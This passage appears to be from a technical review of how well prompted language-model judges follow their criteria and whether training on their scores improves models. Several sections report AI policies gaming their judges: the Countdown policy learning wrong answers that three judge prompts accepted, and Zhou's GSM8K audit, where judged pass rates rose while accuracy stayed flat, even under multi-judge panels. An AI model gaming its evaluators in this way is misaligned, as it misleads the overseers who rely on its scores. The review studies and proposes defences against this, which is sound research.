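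For each training pair, Lee and colleagues chose one message and used its response as the preferred one and a response to one of the other two messages as the rejected one. Li and colleagues call their test Multifaceted-Bench, but the five groups in their results are the sources of these training pairs. The benchmark with that name has 921 prompts from other sources, with reference answers and scoring rubrics. Li and colleagues therefore almost certainly tested on the training pairs, so the preferred response was written under the message that the judge sees, as in the domain test.

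| Pairwise accuracy (%) | Nectar | OpenHermes-Preferences | UltraFeedback | Chatbot Arena | Domain-Specific Preference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EndoRM | 58.25 | 59.86 | 54.97 | 63.19 | 62.21 | 59.32 |
| Pairwise comparison | 55.09 | 57.62 | 54.71 | 56.34 | 57.66 | 56.88 |
| Yes/No verdict | 42.62 | 49.86 | 40.98 | 46.01 | 48.26 | 47.70 |
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 33.51 | 34.71 | 32.89 | 35.95 | 47.09 | 34.41 |

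EndoRM scored highest in all five groups, but its 59% average is low for a test that favours it. The three messages for each instruction probably lead to more similar text than a researcher and a talk show host do. The Yes/No verdict and the rating scored below 50%, most likely because of ties, as in parts of RM-Bench.

A likelihood reward also needs a model that responds to system messages. In early experiments, Lee and colleagues found that open models adapted poorly to detailed system messages, unlike proprietary ones. They suspected that developers had trained the open models with one generic message, such as "You are a helpful assistant". Pretrained models did even worse. When GPT-4-Turbo rated responses to unfamiliar system messages on a scale of 1 to 5, pretrained Llama 3 8B averaged 2.54 and its instruct version averaged 4.10. Part of that gap comes from general writing quality, but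 the gap suggests that a pretrained judge would be harder to control through its system prompt.

### Preferences stated in the user's request

Zhou and Li (2026) wrote the responses in *RMGAP* before the requests. Yi-Chen Li also worked on EndoRM, so a bias against it is unlikely.

Each of the 1,097 items starts with an ordinary prompt. Language models write four responses to it that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Another model reads all four and writes a new user request for each one, describing a situation in which that response is the best choice. For a question about armed robbery, a short, formal definition goes with a request from someone preparing legal documents, and a long, casual explanation with one from someone planning a safety workshop for teenagers. Zhou and Li filtered the items with language models and checked a random 20% by hand.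 For mathematics and code, they also verified that the responses were correct.

The judge isn't given the instructions that produced the responses, so it can't succeed just by recognising its own prompt. The match between request and response is still somewhat artificial, because a model wrote the request after being given the response.

Every response is the best answer to one request and a wrong answer to the other three. A judge that ignores the request and always produces the same ranking therefore gets exactly 50% of pairs right and picks the best of the four responses 25% of the time. Any accuracy above these baselines has to come from using the request.

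| Judge | Pairwise accuracy (%) | Best of four chosen (%) | Same ranking for three wordings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (trained) | 69.97 | 49.16 | 57.95 |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking of the list | 69.77 | 49.27 | 16.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking of the list | 67.83 | 46.75 | 10.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Yes/No verdict | 66.81 | 43.82 | 34.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, EndoRM | 61.30 | 37.16 | below 50 |
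| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ranking of the list | 58.23 | 36.84 | 1.64 |
| A judge that ignores the request | 50 | 25 | 100 |

The best trained model beat every prompted judge on pairwise accuracy, but a prompted model with 235 billion parameters nearly matched it, and a 7-billion-parameter model giving Yes/No verdicts came within about three points. They all chose the best response less than half the time.

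Among the untrained methods, EndoRM trails the Yes/No verdict by 5.5 points here, whereas with the same Qwen model it led by almost 12 points on the pairs from Lee and colleagues. The most likely reason for the reversal is that the preferred response no longer comes from the text given to the judge. Ties may also have lowered the Yes/No verdict's accuracy in the earlier test.

EndoRM's discounting probably hurts it as well. Zhou and Li used a discount factor of 0.93, so the first 50 tokens carry about 97% of the weight, and it may not be clear by then whether a response is brief or long-winded. EndoRM was least accurate on writing tasks (57%), where responses averaged 1,454 tokens. It was most accurate on safety questions (69%), where responses averaged 412 tokens and it slightly beat the Yes/No verdict. Length can't be the whole explanation, because EndoRM reached only 59% on reasoning tasks,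 with responses of about 512 tokens.

RMGAP puts the preference in the user's request, not in the system prompt. A judge that correctly infers what a user needs may still fail to apply a developer's rule, especially when the two conflict. For example, a developer may require brevity in the system prompt while the user asks for every detail. RMGAP has no cases like this, where the judge must prioritize one instruction over the other.

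### Rewording the same preference

Zhou and Li wrote two paraphrases of every request and counted how often each judge ranked the four responses identically for the original and both paraphrases. The rankings matched 58% of the time for the trained model, 35% for the Yes/No verdict, 16% for the 235-billion-parameter model, and less than 2% for the small model that ranked the whole list.

Requiring identical rankings is strict, because four responses form six pairs and every pair must keep its order. If each pair had an independent 90% chance of keeping its order across the three wordings, the whole ranking would stay the same 53% of the time. By the same rough calculation, the Yes/No verdict's 35% corresponds to about 84% for each pair, and the large model's 16% to about 74%. Some of these changes will be swaps between two responses that the judge rated almost equally.

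Response order also adds inconsistency to the figures for ranking the whole list. Zhou and Li shuffled the four responses before every call to reduce order effects, so the three calls usually differed in order as well as wording. A judge that is sensitive to position would change its ranking even if the wording stayed the same. The 16% fairly measures how unstable the whole procedure is, but it probably overstates the effect of paraphrasing.

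Consistency is useful only together with accuracy, since a judge that ignores the request is perfectly consistent. For example, Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO produced rankings about as stable as those of the best trained reward model, but its pairwise accuracy was only 55%. This model's score comes from comparing its probabilities before and after preference training.

Because of this instability, two prompts that a developer intends to mean the same thing can lead the judge to reward different responses. Tests by Garg's group showed that the wording of the question put to the judge matters too. Averaging scores over several wordings should reduce the instability, but it requires more judge calls and can't correct an error that all the wordings share.

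### Training a model to follow written principles

Some researchers train a reward model to apply criteria given in its prompt. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) wrote 200 principles about the content, structure, tone, logic and style of a response, such as using clear, concise language without jargon. They used 150 of these principles to train Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its scores and rankings agreed with a consensus of stronger models. The training data contained about 4,000 ranked lists of responses, equivalent to 173,000 pairs.

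They kept the other 50 principles for a benchmark, RABench. Ten language models answered each prompt while trying to follow the same principle. This is much closer to reinforcement learning than the domain test is, because the judge has to find the response that follows the principle best. In the domain test, only one response was asked to follow the principle.

| Judge | Pairwise accuracy on unseen principles (%) |
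|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 82.5 |
| RewardAnything-8B (trained to follow principles) | 81.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3, prompted | 80.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 72.8 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM (ordinary trained reward model) | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 71.3 |
| RewardAnything-8B, trained and tested without principles | 67.4 |

A judge with fixed preferences does better here than on RMGAP, because a generally good response tends to rank well under many principles. The model in the last row still got 67.4% right with the principles removed from both training and testing. Untrained Qwen3-8B could read the principles and scored 71.3%, only about four points more and about the same as an ordinary reward model that had never learned to follow principles. Its score is therefore weak evidence that the prompt controls what it prefers.

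GPT-4.1 reached 82.5% by prompting alone, so a capable enough model doesn't seem to need special training to apply an unfamiliar principle. Training brought the small model almost to the same level, so its main use is to produce a cheaper judge. The comparison somewhat favours GPT-4.1, because the benchmark's labels come from a consensus of GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Three of the prompted judges in the table were therefore graded partly against rankings they had helped produce. Two people checked each ranking, and Yu and colleagues kept only those that both accepted.

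The trained model writes out its reasoning before it scores, and without that step its accuracy fell from 81.9% to 73.9%. The drop is a reason to doubt that a judge giving a one-token verdict can apply an unfamiliar principle as well as one that reasons first, though a model trained to reason first will do worse when it can't.

Yu and colleagues also varied how they wrote a principle and measured the effect with RM-Bench. Principles with structured rules and a clear order of priorities generally gave higher accuracy, as long as the top priority was the right one. A prompt that lists correctness, concision and friendliness as criteria doesn't specify how to judge a friendly answer that contains an error. A better prompt would state that correctness comes first and that tone matters only between equally correct answers.

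### Using a judge prompt on new cases

Developers often improve a judge's prompt by comparing its scores with labels and rewriting the criteria where the two differ. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes doing this for code quality. The judge rated directories of source code from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability and robustness, and Wahi counted how often its scores exactly matched the reference scores.

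Rewriting the criteria did not measurably improve the judge's agreement with the references. With the first prompt, the judge matched the references on 25 of 54 directories. Wahi then tried stricter definitions, score limits for two kinds of memory leak, and instructions to verify each step. Over these four rounds, the count stayed between 23 and 25. Wahi next kept the criteria the same but had the judge write its rationale before its score instead of after, and the count rose from 23 to 28.

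Wahi suggests that a judge can ignore a criterion but can't avoid following a required order of output. That is plausible, but the evidence is an increase of five directories in single runs with one family of models. The gain also applies to written scores and may not carry over to averaged ratings, where Wang, Zhang and Choi usually found explanations harmful.

Some of the judge's mistakes help explain why more detailed criteria didn't work. One library caught and silently discarded every error, which hides failures from its maintainers. The judge described this as defensive error handling and gave the library 4 out of 5. It had identified the relevant code but wrongly rated it as good, so telling the judge to look more carefully at error handling would not have helped.

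The prompt's accuracy also dropped sharply outside the cases used to tune it. The tuned judge matched the human scores on 80% of a subset of 15 directories (12 of 15). With the same prompt, it matched the reference scores on 51.9% of the full set (28 of 54). If those 28 matches include the 12 from the subset, the judge matched only 16 of the other 39 directories, or 41%.

Fifteen cases are too few to tune a prompt reliably, because each one changes the result by almost seven points. The instructions that Yue and colleagues tuned on 100 items per domain carried over to other items from the same benchmark, but this is an easier test than a new task because those items were labelled under the same rules.

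The labels may also explain part of Wahi's drop. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the directories, apparently the same ones used for tuning. A language model scored the other 39. It had been adjusted to agree with the engineers but was still off by up to 0.3 points on average. Some of the judge's mismatches on those 39 could therefore be errors in the reference scores, but there is no way to tell how many without human scores.

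## Whether training on a fixed prompted judge improves a model

A judge that follows its prompt imperfectly is still useful if a policy trained on its scores gets better. Only a training run can test this, and how much it proves depends on its controls. Comparing the trained policy with the untrained model shows whether anything improved. Repeating the run with random rewards shows whether the judge's scores caused the improvement, because reinforcement learning can raise test scores for other reasons. Repeating it with a trained reward model, or with a program that checks answers, shows how much performance a developer loses by using a prompted judge instead. None of the experiments with a fixed judge described here includes all three controls.

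### Summaries and chat

Direct RLAIF was the clearest early test of training without a reward model. In 2023, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2 XS, a small Google model, to summarise Reddit posts and used the result as the starting policy. The judge was an instruction-tuned version of PaLM 2 XS that had not been through reinforcement learning. The reward for each summary was the judge's averaged rating.

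Human evaluators preferred the trained policy's summaries to the starting policy's 74% of the time. Lee and colleagues also trained a policy with a separate reward model fitted to the same judge's preferences, and evaluators preferred its summaries to the starting policy's 68% of the time. When evaluators compared the two trained policies directly, they preferred the one trained without the reward model 60% of the time. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because a reward model copies the judge's preferences imperfectly and becomes outdated as the policy changes, but their experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

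For helpful chat, the judge and the starting policy were exactly the same model. Evaluators preferred the trained policy 66% of the time, compared with 64% for a policy trained on human preferences and 63% for one trained on the preferences of the much larger PaLM 2 L. These differences are too small to rank the methods.

Policies trained with reward models wrote longer responses than the starting policy. The extra length may have swayed the evaluators, although those policies stayed ahead after a correction for it. Length could also explain part of direct RLAIF's lead. The result is still unusually good evidence because people compared the responses, whereas in many later experiments another language model scores the trained policy.

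### Mathematics with a likelihood reward

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition mathematics problems, with EndoRM as the reward and a fixed copy of the same model as the judge. The reward did not use the correct answers.

| Accuracy (%) | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | Minerva | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.0 | 42.3 | 63.0 | 12.1 | 28.4 | 33.0 |
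| After training | 20.4 | 49.4 | 67.4 | 22.8 | 34.2 | 38.8 |

Accuracy rose on all five tests, but more than a third of the total gain came from Minerva. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so its 1.4-point gain amounts to less than half a problem.

The only comparison is with the untrained model, which is a serious gap because this model also improves when the reward is random. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on correct answers, according to the survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026). Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and also found gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not for a Llama model.

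Li and colleagues' model improved by 4.4 points on MATH-500. The two experiments used different settings, so comparing them doesn't show that EndoRM is worse than random rewards. But Li and colleagues didn't test a random reward, which might have produced the same improvement in their set-up.

Researchers disagree about how a random reward can help. The training algorithm limits how far each update can change a token's probability. One possible explanation is that this limit strengthens habits the model already has, in this case reasoning in the style of computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards combined with this limit mainly change how widely the model spreads its probabilities. This change resembles sharpening, which a likelihood reward produces directly.

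Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that meaningless rewards make Qwen2.5 retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. A third view is that strong models can benefit from random rewards regardless of model family. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open.

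The starting score of 33.0 is probably also too low. Li and colleagues tested the model with its official chat template, the fixed formatting that surrounds a conversation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that this template substantially lowers Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy before training. Some of the gain could therefore come from the model getting used to the template and learning to finish its answers cleanly, which raises accuracy without improving the mathematics. One of Li and colleagues' examples fits this explanation. Before training, the model failed a problem and drifted into nonsense and Python code, but after training it gave a short, clear solution.

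EndoRM's discounting is another reason for doubt, because it leaves the final answer of a long solution with almost no weight in the reward.

The most important missing control is a run with random rewards and everything else, including the template, unchanged. A run that rewarded only tidy formatting would also help, and one that used the same judge's Yes/No verdicts as rewards would show whether the likelihood reward has any advantage. The random-reward run would still be needed with a different model family. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt also included an instruction to solve a math problem, as they did with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Random updates can apparently make a model's existing ability easier to use.

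Likelihood has firmer support as a reward when it is measured on a known good answer. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026), a policy wrote out its reasoning and was then rewarded with the log-probability of a reference answer. On mathematics, this did as well as or better than rewarding correct final answers with 1 and wrong ones with 0. On long answers, it only matched ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers, and the policy's reasoning shrank to very little. The policy itself supplies the probabilities, so these experiments don't test a fixed judge. They also use reference answers, which EndoRM doesn't have.

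### Puzzles and integrals with a verdict reward

In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 7B using verdicts of "correct" or "incorrect" from a fixed copy of the same model. The judge did not improve, because its weights never changed.

The first task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 19, one solution is 7 × 3 − 2. The judge received only the text the policy had marked as its answer, so that a persuasive explanation couldn't raise the score.

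Simonds and colleagues tried four judge prompts. With the most explicit one, the policy improved by about 20% over its starting point, as much as a policy trained with a program that checked every answer. With the other three, the policy learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, and its real performance suffered.

This is stronger evidence than the EndoRM run. The best prompt lost little or nothing compared with an exact checker, and the failed prompts show that the outcome depended on what the judge rewarded. However, Simonds and colleagues arrived at the successful prompt by repeatedly reducing the number of wrong answers the judge accepted, which required knowing which answers were wrong. For a task without an exact checker, a developer would need labelled examples to do this.

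For the second task, integration, the model generated 9,000 practice problems, solved them, and judged its own solutions. It then scored 43% on the qualifying exam of the 2025 MIT Integration Bee, a student competition. Simonds and colleagues report this as an 8% improvement over the starting model. The exam has only 20 problems, so even a gain of 8 percentage points would amount to fewer than two problems. Performance then levelled off, probably because the judge was too weak to help further.

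Simonds and colleagues got a larger gain when they used GPT-4o to judge a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained to imitate DeepSeek's reasoning. The Qwen model's exam score rose from 50% to 67% and was still improving when they stopped because of the cost. GPT-4o scored only 42% on the same exam, so a judge can help a model that solves more problems than the judge does. This is expected if checking an integral is easier than finding it. Neither integration run had a random-reward control.

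### Intentions, feelings and preferences

Some questions have a labelled answer that no calculation can confirm, such as whether a remark is sarcastic. In *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*, Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on four such tasks: explaining why a person in a video did something, classifying a speaker's sentiment, deciding whether a clip contained a joke, and giving advice that respected preferences the user stated or implied earlier.

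In one baseline from the paper that proposes RLCE, a frozen copy of the starting model judged the answers directly. RLCE also uses a frozen copy but gives it a different task.

| Score (0 to 100, average of three runs) | Intention | Sentiment | Humour | User preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3.5-9B | 55.25 | 64.86 | 63.11 | 44.72 |
| Frozen copy judges answers directly | 57.33 | 67.35 | 60.44 | 46.73 |
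| Rubrics as Rewards (fixed criteria) | 55.60 | 65.03 | 64.72 | 56.45 |
| RLCE | 58.48 | 70.93 | 69.46 | 75.38 |

Direct judging gained between 2.0 and 2.5 points on three tasks and lost 2.7 on humour. The humour test has only 224 clips, so the loss is about six clips and could be due to chance. Direct judging still had the best average rank among the seven baselines.

RLCE first collects the different answers the policy has given to a question. For each pair of answers, the frozen copy writes tests that would favour one over the other. If "Nice job" could be praise or sarcasm, a useful test is whether the speaker's tone contradicts the words. The copy then checks each test against the video or text. An answer's score is:

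score = share of supporting tests that pass − share of opposing tests that pass

The policy gets a reward of 1 for the highest-scoring answer and 0 for the others, plus a small reward for correct formatting. The method counts each distinct answer once, so an answer gets no advantage from being common.

Training with the same frozen model produced a policy that scored either 47 or 75 on user preferences, depending on how the researchers used the model. In single runs that changed one part of RLCE at a time, writing tests for each answer separately lowered the preference score from 77.8 to 68.5. Keeping the same tests throughout training lowered it to 46.6, hardly better than no training. Writing new tests during training matters most here because the policy writes free text, and tests written for early answers may not fit later ones.

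Human labels affected the results, although they were not used in the rewards. For every method, Ong and colleagues used scores on labelled validation data to choose which version of the trained policy to test.

### Long writing

*ACE-RL* compared two ways of using a judge to score texts that have no answer key, such as a 2,000-word report or story. The judge either gave a general quality rating or worked through a checklist for each request, scoring each requirement 1 if fully met, 0.5 if partly met and 0 if not met. The table gives scores on WritingBench, a set of 1,000 writing requests.

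| Judge | Qwen2.5-1.5B as policy | Qwen3-4B as policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 44.58 | 72.43 |
| Qwen3-4B, general rating | 59.57 | 78.16 |
| Qwen3-8B, general rating | 61.25 | 79.65 |
| Qwen3-4B, checklist | 71.30 | 81.76 |
| Qwen3-8B, checklist | 75.68 | 82.56 |

Qwen3-4B scored 81.76 when it judged its own responses with checklists, better than the 79.65 it scored with general ratings from a judge twice its size. For both policies, switching from ratings to checklists helped more than doubling the judge's size did.

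The paper's description of this as a model improving itself without a larger judge is only partly true, because Qwen3-235B, a model almost sixty times as large, wrote the checklists and set a target length for each text. The small judge only had to check about five specific points per response. The self-judged run with general ratings relied less on the larger model, so its gain of 5.7 points is better evidence of what a model can do with its own judgement.

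Half of the checklist reward also comes from a length formula. A response within 20% of the target length gets the full 1.0, and the value falls slowly outside that range, to 0.86 for a response half as long as requested. The formula therefore probably affects training less than its share of the reward suggests, except when a response is far too long, such as when it repeats itself endlessly. WritingBench's criteria include length, so if the runs with general ratings did not use this formula, part of the checklist's lead comes from it.

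A language model trained for the purpose scored the WritingBench responses, and its verdicts match human verdicts in over 80% of cases. The researchers also asked people to compare responses to real requests. These raters preferred the Qwen3-4B policy trained with checklists to both the untrained model and the policy trained with general ratings, so the gain is not just an artifact of the automatic scorer.

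### Medical and scientific advice

*Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested self-judging on medical questions and scientific explanations, using a frozen copy of each starting policy as its judge. The datasets supply weighted criteria for each question, and the judge answers "True" or "False" for each criterion. In the plain version, the policy receives the weight of every criterion the judge marks "True".

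Grad2Reward also estimates which tokens in the response led the judge to its verdict. It calculates how the log-probability of the verdict would change with small changes to the numbers that represent each token, turns the results into shares that add up to one, and divides the reward for the criterion among the tokens according to those shares. If the judge decides that a response gives proper warning of an allergic reaction, the words "stop taking it and call a doctor" might get most of the reward. This gives the training algorithm more precise information about what to reinforce. The judge needs no training for this, but the developer needs access to its weights.

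| Average over four tests | Untrained | Plain verdict reward | Grad2Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 34.3 | 41.7 | 44.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 47.4 | 49.6 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 54.3 | 56.2 | 59.7 |

The plain verdict reward improved all three models, by 7.4 points for the smallest and about 2 points for each of the others. The gains were smaller when a second language model did the scoring, at about 4.4, 1.6 and 1.6 points. Two of the models belong to the Llama family, which gained little from random rewards on mathematics, so the improvement is less likely to have come from training regardless of the reward.

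Dividing the reward among tokens helped further, though one table in the paper makes the gain look larger than it was. The table compares alternative ways to divide the reward, but its row for the plain verdict reward repeats the untrained model's scores. The plain reward's correct average is 41.7, practically the same as the two alternatives' 41.3 and 41.9. Whether dividing the reward helps therefore depends on the method.

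A larger judge made little difference with Grad2Reward. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy averaged 44.6 when it judged itself and 45.3 with a 30-billion-parameter judge. The difference was probably small because the criteria were supplied to the judge. Checking whether a response mentions a particular warning is much easier than deciding what good medical advice should include, which takes expertise.

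The experiment is also limited as evidence about self-judging because the trained policies were scored on the same kind of criteria used in training. They may have learned to cover more of the expected points without knowing more. Results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, suggest this. After training on science questions, policies got 24.7% right with the plain verdict reward and 26.1% with Grad2Reward, while guessing among the four options would average 25%.

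### Why accuracy on labelled pairs predicts training results poorly

*CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge's pairwise accuracy, the natural basis for choosing one, is only loosely related to the result of training with it. Hu, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with two judges and tested it on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. Both judges had special training, so the comparison is evidence about the value of benchmarks, not about prompting.

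CE-RM-4B averaged 77.4% on five benchmarks and CompassJudger1-32B averaged 56.5%. Training with either judge raised the policy's score on the original Arena-Hard by almost the same amount, from 66.5 to 75.7 with CE-RM-4B and to 75.0 with CompassJudger1-32B. On the creative writing part of the newer version, the score rose from 14.4 to 42.9 with CE-RM-4B but only to 27.1 with CompassJudger1-32B. The more accurate judge produced the higher score both times, but the judges' benchmark averages did not predict how large the difference would be.

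Training settings can matter as much as the judge. When Hu and colleagues had the policy write eight responses per prompt instead of four, the result on creative writing for the policy trained with CompassJudger rose from 27.1 to 39.4, even though the judge and its benchmark accuracy were the same.

Part of the problem is that many judges and benchmarks compare two responses at a time, whereas training usually needs a separate score for every response in a group. Hu and colleagues also point to criteria that change between responses. If a judge writes its criteria after reading each response, it may mark one email on politeness and the next on clarity, which makes the two scores hard to compare. When the researchers had Qwen3-Max write one set of criteria from the query alone, instead of separate criteria for each response, accuracy rose by 0.3 points on a benchmark with two responses per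 query, 1.0 with four, and 1.5 with six. Testing only on isolated pairs would therefore underestimate the effect of changing criteria.

Pairwise accuracy also treats all mistakes alike. Suppose the policy writes eight responses, which form 28 pairs. One judge ranks the best seven in the correct order but puts the worst response above them, so training on its scores reinforces the worst response most strongly. Another judge reverses the order within the best three, the middle three and the worst two, so training reinforces the third-best response most strongly. Both judges get seven pairs wrong, so both have an accuracy of 75%.

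Ong and colleagues use a more relevant measure, the share of variation in reward that separates correct answers from wrong ones. On the sentiment task, this share was roughly 65% to 85% for RLCE and 30% to 36% for two methods based on written criteria. The rest is variation among answers that are equally right or equally wrong, so it pushes the policy in directions unrelated to accuracy.

Labelled pairs are also fixed, while the policy changes during training. Simonds and colleagues used four judge prompts for Countdown. Early in training, the judge rejected nearly all wrong answers with each prompt, so the prompts would have scored about equally on a test at that point. Three of them failed once the policy had found answers that fooled the judge.

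A judge's accuracy matters when everything else is the same, but the way its judgments are used in training can make up for a 15-point difference in accuracy. Lee and colleagues trained two policies that differed only in how well the judge's labels agreed with human preferences, and evaluators preferred the one with the more accurate labels. In their direct RLAIF run, they trained a policy directly on the ratings of a small judge, which agreed with people on only 62.7% of summary pairs when asked to compare them. That policy beat the starting point 74% of the time. The policy trained with a reward model fitted to the preferences of PaLM 2 L, which agreed with people on 78.0% of pairs, beat the starting point 71% of the time.

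## What happens to the judge's accuracy as training goes on

A judge whose weights never change can still become less accurate during training, because the policy produces fewer of the wrong answers the judge rejects and more of the ones it accepts. In the work of Simonds and colleagues, for example, the policy learned to fool three of the four judge prompts. Measuring this effect requires a separate way to check answers, one that neither the judge nor the policy can use.

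### An audit with a hidden answer key

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) ran such an audit on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote four answers to each training question, then judged them without seeing the correct one. Zhou paired accepted and rejected answers to the same question and trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the accepted answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. Zhou used the correct answers to 1,319 test questions only for the audit, never in a prompt or a reward.

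The judge's pass rate (the share of test answers it accepted) rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy stayed at about 0.20. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones and left the rest of the training unchanged, accuracy rose by 0.03 and the judge did not become more lenient. The inflated pass rate therefore came from the judge's rewards, not from DPO itself.

The policy and the judge were the same model, so training might have made the judge more lenient. To test this, Zhou had the original, untrained judge score answers from before and after training. On 128 of the questions, it accepted 65% of the untrained policy's wrong answers and 89% of the trained policy's. Most of the change was therefore in the answers, and a fixed judge would have accepted almost as many of them. The accepted wrong answers were shorter after training than before and neatly laid out, but their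 arithmetic was wrong.

The effect doesn't appear in every run. With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose by 0.16 to 0.21 in three of five runs, while accuracy stayed flat. It didn't rise in the other two, although the five runs differed only in their random seed.

### How large the gap can get

The gap between the pass rate and the true accuracy follows from the judge's two kinds of error. Let a be the policy's accuracy, f the judge's false-positive rate, and m the share of correct answers that it rejects. Then:

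pass rate = a × (1 − m) + (1 − a) × f

gap = pass rate − a = (1 − a) × f − a × m

Since f can't be above 1 and m can't be below 0, the gap can't be larger than 1 − a.

In one of the runs above, the trained judge accepted 96.5% of correct answers and 90.6% of wrong ones. Given 1,000 answers with an accuracy of 0.20, it would accept 193 of the 200 correct ones and 725 of the 800 wrong ones. The gap between the pass rate (0.92) and the accuracy would be 0.72, close to the maximum of 0.80. Only 21% of the accepted answers would be correct, compared with 20% of all answers, so acceptance is almost no evidence that an answer is correct.

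This bound holds by arithmetic, because a pass rate can't exceed 1, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. It can help identify which training runs have room for a large gap.

| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Measured gap | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 93% |
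| Qwen3-4B, similar problems, step-by-step reasoning | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 0.89 | 0.11 | −0.04 | not reported |

Zhou deliberately kept the model's accuracy low in the first two rows by turning off its reasoning mode and requiring a fixed output format. When the model could reason step by step, the gap shrank to 0.09. The judge still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, but the model gave few of them. On TruthfulQA the gap was slightly negative because the judge wrongly rejected more answers than it wrongly accepted.

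The headline result therefore comes from an artificial handicap, but a policy can also have low accuracy for ordinary reasons. Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning normally, solved about 30% of a set of recent programming problems. When it judged its own programs before any training, it overestimated their pass rate by 0.28. Zhou then had it write 16 programs per problem and kept one that the judge accepted. This selection raised the gap between the judged and actual pass rates from 0.20 with one program to 0.59 with 16, while the share that passed the hidden tests rose only from 0.27 to 0.29.

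### Why adding judges did not cure it

One defence is to accept an answer only if several unrelated judges all accept it. Zhou had other models score the answers that the 4-billion-parameter policy wrote before and after it was trained with its own verdicts as the reward.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training (%) | Wrong answers accepted after (%) | Correct answers accepted after (%) |
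|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy itself) | 65 | 91 | 97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48 | 57 | 65 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76 | 92 | 97 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57 | 77 | 93 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all agree | 44 | 55 | 64 |

The wrong answers became more convincing to judges that weren't used in training. Requiring all three judges to accept an answer removed almost half of the wrong ones, but also more than a third of the correct ones, so the panel was hardly better than a single judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. All three accepted 55% of the wrong answers, rather than the 47% expected if their mistakes were independent, because they tended to accept the same ones.

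Using the panel's unanimous verdict as the reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. A fourth judge, not used in the reward, went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to accepting 85%, and accuracy did not improve.

Zhou explains this with a small proof. If each judge is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it looks, then so is the panel, whether or not the answer is correct. This holds under any voting rule in which an extra acceptance never counts against an answer. Training that makes wrong answers more plausible therefore makes the panel more likely to accept them. The proof assumes that the judges differ only in how they respond to plausibility, so it doesn't cover a judge with different information, such as one that can run a program.

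### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's remedy changes the judge's procedure but not its weights. When the judge was told to solve the problem independently before scoring, and to reject the answer when unsure, the false-positive rate was still 0.719. In the commit-first version, the judge had to write a line beginning "My answer:" before comparing anything, and an answer passed only if it matched that line. This lowered the false-positive rate to 0.012, which is about one wrong answer accepted in a set of only 128 questions.

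Under this rule, a wrong answer passes only if the judge independently makes the same mistake, so the false-positive rate can't exceed the judge's own error rate on those problems. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of them when it could reason, which limited the false-positive rate to about 7%. The actual rate was lower because two wrong solutions often give different numbers. Hiding the policy's answer from the judge worked equally well on the full test set, where the judge accepted 97% of correct answers and about 1% of wrong ones.

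Zhou credits making the judge commit to an answer, but the commit-first version also replaced the judge's score with an exact match, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed. In the Gemma runs, extra reasoning may have helped too, because the ordinary judge could write up to 256 tokens and the one that solved the problem could write up to 2,048.

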